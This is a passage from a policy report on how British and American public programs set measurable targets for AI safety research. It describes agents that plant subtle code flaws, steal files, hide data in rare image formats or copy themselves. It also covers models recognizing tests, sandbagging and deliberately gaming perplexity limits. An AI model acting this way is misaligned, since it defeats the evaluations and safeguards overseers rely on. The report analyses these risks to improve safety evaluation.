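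This is a good argument for leaving the research agenda open, but a weaker one for omitting measures. *Picking the Right Challenges for Genesis Mission*, from the Washington think tank IFP, urges the department to offer quantifiable outcomes and asks Congress to require clarity about the mission's concrete goals. The department could specify such outcomes without predicting discoveries. For GridFM, it could publish the required accuracy, the computer used and the speed of the best existing simulator, then ask grid operators to check the result. For a project whose outcome nobody can foresee, it could promise only a date for an outside review. The mission's broad aim can stay loose, but the department would need to choose a measure of productivity soon, because each year without one makes it harder to establish the baseline for the ten-year doubling.

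## Targets in public programs that fund AI safety research today

DARPA can count the lemmas that an AI system proves, but a sponsor of AI safety research wants evidence that something harmful won't happen, even in situations nobody has tried. Public funders in Britain and the United States have set targets for this research in different ways, from demanding mathematical proofs to letting each research team define its own success.

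### Safeguarded AI and its original goals

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder modeled partly on DARPA, started its £59 million Safeguarded AI program in 2024. In the program's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) objected to the two usual ways of checking a model before release. Evaluators ask the model a list of questions and estimate how often its answers are unsafe, or skilled users try to provoke it into doing something dangerous. Both methods can find problems, but finding none provides little assurance, because the public will try things the testers never thought of.

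David Dalrymple, the program's first director, wanted a guarantee that covered every plausible situation. He proposed a "gatekeeper", which works in four steps:

1. AI models help experts write a mathematical model of the place where a system will operate, such as a power grid, and a specification of what counts as safe. People check both.
2. Engineers train an AI controller for the task.
3. Another AI model searches for a proof that the controller keeps the risk of harm below a set limit in every situation the mathematical model allows.
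4. A small, simple program checks the proof. The operator uses the controller only if the proof is valid.

Nobody has to trust the AI that found the proof, because the checking program is simple enough for people to verify.

Dalrymple's sample specification set a limit of 1 in 10,000 on the probability that the controller harms someone who would have been unharmed if the AI had done nothing. Harm from a hospital losing electricity would count if the controller caused the outage, but not if a storm would have cut the power anyway.

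Even this careful formula is ambiguous. If "nothing" means a grid without any control, the grid would soon fail, so the controller could cause a great deal of harm that would technically have happened anyway. The period also matters, because a risk of 1 in 10,000 per day adds up to about 3.6 percent per year.

Each part of the program had its own demonstration goal.

| Area | What the teams had to show | Who would judge it |
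|---|---|---|
| Tooling | Experts who are not mathematicians can write models and safety specifications, and software can check proofs about them | Reviewers, users and other teams in the program |
| Machine learning | In simulation, a controller with a proven limit on risk performs better and withstands mishaps better than uncertified ones | The applications teams, using their own benchmarks |
| Applications | An organization uses such a system in its real operations | In effect, the organization that adopts it |

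By the end of the program, ARIA wanted at least one system that beat existing operations on both performance and robustness, in an application that would be worth billions of pounds if everyone adopted it. Unlike DARPA's target for mathematics, the goal included a baseline, but it did not specify how large the improvement had to be. A controller that wasted only 0.1 percent less electricity could qualify.

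Dalrymple also hoped to persuade AI developers everywhere to use superhuman AI only inside systems with such guarantees. In his simplified game-theory model, they could agree to this if making AI safe took less than 15 years and the restricted systems earned more than 5 percent of what unrestricted AI would. A program lasting a few years could not test either number.

### How ARIA changed the program

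ARIA had planned to give £18 million to one nonprofit for the machine learning work. In November 2025, just before applications closed, it stopped the competition. In the ARIA interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. He now thought that companies' ordinary models would soon have many of the skills he had wanted to fund, and that ARIA would probably have rejected all the applicants anyway. The agency moved the money to tooling.

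ARIA then canceled the second phase of its work on physical systems, such as energy grids and supply chains, and chose cybersecurity as its main application. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page, progress had disproved the hypothesis that companies might not make high-risk AI openly available. A gatekeeper offers much less protection if people can get equally powerful AI without one. Nora Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as director, adds in the revised thesis of May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, that international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She wanted to make society more resilient instead.

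The program is due to finish at the end of 2027. Ammann defines its success, in the narrow sense, as "credible proof points" that AI can help verify important systems, along with tools that make this possible. As AI improves, she also plans to keep revising what counts as ambitious.

ARIA explained these changes publicly as it made them, which DARPA largely failed to do when Strategic Computing turned from AI to high-performance computing. But ARIA also dropped the part of its plan that most resembled a capability target, so the program will not test whether a gatekeeper could run part of a power grid better than existing systems by 2027.

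The earlier work produced some intermediate results. One team, led by the start-up HASH, interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains and built mathematical models of the processes they described. The theory teams intend to produce a dissertation-length definition of languages for describing systems and proofs. ARIA's *Funded projects* listed some of these theory projects as closed in September 2026 and others as still active. These are reasonable research products, but they aren't evidence that any AI system is safe.

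### Eight-week targets in cybersecurity

*Safeguarded AI* (2026), ARIA's cybersecurity call for proposals, shows the new approach most clearly. ARIA first offered £20 million, and by late November 2026 it was backing eight projects with £22 million. Teams use AI to build security software and prove that it behaves as specified. One possible target is software that decides which devices may join a private network. Its specification might require that a device lose all access once an administrator revokes the device's permission.

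Each team works in eight-week sprints. It spends six weeks building and verifying a component, and then an independent red team attacks it for a week. In the last week, the builders study the red team's report and agree with ARIA's staff on their next target.

ARIA lists nine criteria for judging a project, including how precise the specification is, how well the component performs under attack and how likely anyone is to adopt it. It gives no weights or thresholds, so reasonable judges could disagree about whether to rate a small component with a complete proof above a large one with a partial proof.

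ARIA could have set a numerical target for at least one of these criteria, how much AI speeds up the work. ARIA reports that people took about 27 person-years to verify the 9,300 lines of seL4, the core of an operating system, or roughly 340 lines per person per year. At that rate, a team of two to four would verify about 80 to 160 lines in six weeks, so a team that verified 1,000 lines of similar difficulty in that time would be working roughly 6 to 13 times as fast.

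The independent red team is a clear improvement on the 1976 speech test, which the builders ran themselves. It can watch the builders' work throughout the sprint, so it doesn't have to start from nothing in the seventh week. But ARIA planned for a red team to handle three to five systems at once, and eight projects could overload it. A week without a successful attack is also the kind of evidence Dalrymple found inadequate in 2024.

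The proof covers more situations than the attackers can try, but only those in the specification. ARIA acknowledges that a specification may omit methods that real attackers use. A proof about the network software would not stop an employee from approving a criminal's laptop. ARIA estimates that only 30 to 40 percent of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks that don't rely on tricking people or compromising suppliers.

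ARIA's program page did not list any red-team results in late November 2026.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with more than £15 million from governments, companies and charities. Alignment research studies how to make AI systems do what people intend. Geoffrey Irving, then AISI's chief scientist, said in the UK government's launch announcement that progress was too slow. The project did not include a way to measure that progress.

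AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the program's goals as two questions. The first is how to prevent AI systems from taking actions that threaten collective security, even if they try to, and the second is how to design systems that don't try. Both questions describe important problems, but neither specifies a level of performance or a date.

More than 800 applicants from 42 countries applied for funding. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* reports that AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, with £27 million available by February 2026. That averages up to £450,000 per project. OpenAI contributed £5.6 million.

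Three of the projects show why a common test would be difficult, since a score that suited one would be meaningless for the other two. LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building an AI system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. Economists at Yale and MIT are studying how rules and incentives could control AI systems. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are testing a training method whose results should follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model it produces.

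AISI therefore judges each project by its own plan. Under *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, experts first rate a proposal on relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the strength of the team. An AISI adviser helps shortlisted applicants improve their proposals, and a panel that excludes the adviser assesses the final version. Researchers normally receive funding monthly, after they report on agreed milestones. When a project ends, the Alignment Project's own staff decide whether the team has delivered what it promised.

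This resembles how Britain's Science Research Council funded projects before it asked Lighthill to review AI research. It can show whether 60 teams kept their promises but not whether AI systems became safer, which is the kind of question a government is likely to ask about the whole fund.

AISI planned a second round for summer 2026, but its project page now describes the program as closed and a similar one as unlikely that year. Irving and others from AISI's alignment team helped found a nonprofit research organization, described in *Resolution (fka Sequent)*. *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* reports the nonprofit's first large source of funding. The grant is worth about £119 million, more than four times the Alignment Project's first round. This conversion uses the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution, which OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*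 gives as $7.5 million.

### Two American programs

The US National Science Foundation (NSF) announced the Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program in 2023. NSF planned to spend $20 million on it together with Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy, the private funder since renamed Coefficient Giving. NSF announced the first $10.9 million in grants that October.

In its solicitation, NSF asked researchers to state precisely what safety guarantee their system would provide, and to support it with mathematical proof, or with analysis and experiments. NSF acknowledged that a fixed test set gives limited assurance about how a system will behave in new conditions, and that proving a system safe for every possible input may be impossible. Researchers could instead test their systems in realistic but deliberately pessimistic conditions.

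The program therefore had a standard of evidence but no common level of performance. One team might promise that a drone will avoid obstacles in strong wind, and another that a medical program will recognize unfamiliar cases. Expert reviewers chose the proposals, and other scientists judge the resulting papers. This review works well for deciding whether each guarantee is sound, but NSF cannot add the guarantees together to measure how much safer AI has become.

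Patrick Shafto, who manages DARPA's AI Quantified program, which began in 2024, wants to find out whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee what an AI system is able to do. A system that identifies 95 percent of vehicles in a set of test photographs may do much worse in fog or in another country. A useful guarantee would specify how widely the 95 percent figure applies, from a single problem to a whole class of problems.

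A natural way to judge AI Quantified is to check whether its predictions come true. Evaluators could ask a team to predict a system's error rate in ten new settings and then run the system in each. If the team predicts an error rate between 4 and 6 percent and the result is 20 percent, the guarantee has failed, even if the system is excellent. This test is easier to write than a safety target because evaluators don't have to agree on how safe a system should be.

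### Why safety targets are harder to write than the speech target

HARPY made errors often enough for testers to count them. If a system makes no mistakes in 29 independent test sentences, testers can be 95 percent confident that its true error rate is below 10 percent. To show with the same confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 attempts, they need about 30,000 attempts without a failure, and for less than once in a million they need about 3 million. They must also draw these attempts from the conditions in which the system will be used, and nobody knows all of those in advance.

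Some failures are also hard to recognize. A person who asks a speech system for papers by Feigenbaum can tell if it finds the wrong ones. But if an AI agent writes 5,000 lines of code and deliberately includes one subtle security flaw, the code may pass every test, and the evaluators would record a success. Even if they found the flaw, they might take it for an honest mistake.

AI systems can also recognize some tests. Joe Needham and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models a mixture of test transcripts and records of real use. The best model's ratings would have marked a random test transcript as more likely to be a test than a random real one about 83 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for people. A model that behaved well only when tested would need this ability, so good behavior in a recognizable test is weaker evidence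 of good behavior in real use than it appears, although recognizing a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in it.

Human speech was no harder to understand when people spoke to HARPY in 1976 than it had been in 1971. Safety researchers face a problem that can get harder during a program, because companies keep releasing stronger models. Safeguarded AI changed course for this reason less than two years after it began. A safeguard that stops today's model may fail against one that can find a flaw in it, so a target that doesn't specify how strong a model the safeguard must stop can become outdated without anyone noticing.

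### The Alignment Project's first goal as a specification

The 1971 study group would have turned the Alignment Project's first question into a list. The example list below covers one dangerous action, stealing secret files, and its figures are invented.

| Part | Specification |
|---|---|
| Task | Prevent an AI agent from sending secret files out of a company's network while it does ordinary programming work |
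| Model strength | Any model that can complete up to half of a fixed set of programming tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours |
| Conditions | The agent has normal access to the company's tools; attackers know how the safeguards work and have trained the agent to steal files |
| Measures | Share of attempted thefts that succeed; share of honest tasks that the agent still completes |
| Thresholds | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 thefts, with 95 percent confidence; at least 95 percent as many honest tasks as without safeguards |
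| Date | December 2028 |
| Resources | The safeguards add at most 10 percent to the cost of running the agent |
| Judge | A team that built neither the model nor the safeguards |

The second measure keeps a safeguard from passing simply by blocking all network traffic, which would stop every theft but let the agent do very little work. Klatt criticized the speech target for not requiring a language people could comfortably use, and a safety target needs a similar requirement.

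Evaluators could run this test by attempting about 3,000 thefts, most of which they could automate, and a team would pass if none succeeded. Passing would be a useful achievement, and a sponsor could compare one team's safeguards with another's. But the test would leave several parts of the original question unanswered.

The attackers have to train the agent to steal because the evaluators can't wait for a model to try it unprompted. A model that developed this aim by itself might steal at a better moment or cooperate with another model. The evaluators also can't be sure that the trained agent is performing as well as it can, and if it deliberately performs badly, the safeguards will look stronger than they are.

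The 3,000 attempts would also be less informative than they seem. If the safeguard fails only when an agent hides data in a rare type of image file, and none of the attackers thinks of this, even 3 million attempts won't find the failure. The 95 percent confidence applies only to the kinds of attack in the test, and there is no statistical method for estimating how many kinds are missing.

The limit on model strength also leaves out later, stronger models. If the length of task that models can handle doubled every six months, a model at the 40-hour limit in December 2028 would have successors that could handle 160-hour tasks a year later, and the test result might not hold for them. A sponsor could repeat the test with each new model, but only once that model had been built.

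Finally, the specification replaces "collective security" with secret files. File theft is a fairly good stand-in for some serious dangers, such as an agent copying its own software to another computer, but a poor one for others, such as an agent giving persuasive but harmful advice to an official.

### OpenAI's perplexity proposal

A target or law that depends on a model's strength requires a way to measure that strength. On November 30, 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (The Next Web, 2026) reports that the limits would change over time and that companies would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested perplexity as the measure.

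IBM's speech researchers used perplexity to compare the difficulty of tasks, but it also measures how well a model predicts text, with lower perplexity meaning better prediction. An agreement might therefore forbid companies to go below a perplexity of 8, for example, until they had shown that their safeguards worked. The companies would have to measure perplexity on the same text and in the same units, because models divide words into pieces differently.

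Perplexity is attractive because it is an exact number that needs no human judge. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), where he published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate. But he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that using it would push them toward more reinforcement learning.

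Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, such as writing a working program. It can make a model a much better programmer without making it better at predicting ordinary text, so a company that had reached the perplexity limit could use it to keep making its model more capable. Gaming is also a particular danger because a company near the limit would want a bad score, unlike ARPA's speech teams, who wanted good ones, and it is easy to make a model predict text badly on purpose.

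Kaplan's objections are convincing against using perplexity as the only limit, but weaker against using it alongside tests of what models can do, since a company would then have to manipulate several measures at once. For the file-theft specification, the length of programming task a model can complete is more relevant than perplexity, although it costs more to test and a model could deliberately do badly on it too.

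### Whether fixed measures would distort the research

Suppose AISI paid researchers to reduce the share of dangerous requests that a model answers. A team could quickly improve the score by training the model to refuse anything that resembled the test questions. But the model might still answer a dangerous request phrased in a new way, and any hidden aims it had would be unchanged. The economists and the Stanford physicists might not affect the score for years, so they would lose their funding to people with less important ideas.

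Researchers don't yet know which approach will work, which is a serious argument against a single score for the whole field. ARIA's experience also shows the risk of committing to a plan too early. If the agency had felt bound by its 2024 thesis, it would probably have spent £18 million developing skills that it expected ordinary commercial models to acquire anyway.

The argument is much weaker against fixed measures for individual projects. Silverstein and Ganguli's method should produce training results that follow a known distribution. They could write down the predicted distribution, train 100 small models and compare the results with it. That test would not distort their research, because it checks the claim they are already making. Other researchers would also learn something if the prediction failed.

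AISI may already have agreed on milestones of this kind with its grantees, but its guidance does not commit it to publishing them or its final assessments. Publishing both would take little effort and would let outsiders see how many of the 60 projects confirmed their main idea. A sponsor of risky research should expect many ideas to be wrong, so a low share would not mean the fund had failed.

ARIA's sprints offer another way to limit the distortion, since a badly chosen target lasts only eight weeks. But a team that misses a hard target may agree on an easier one for the next sprint. ARIA already requires teams to publish their specifications and proofs, and it wants the red team's reports to be clear enough to serve as an external record. If it publishes those reports with the target each team declared at the start of the sprint, outsiders can check whether the targets got harder as the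 models improved.
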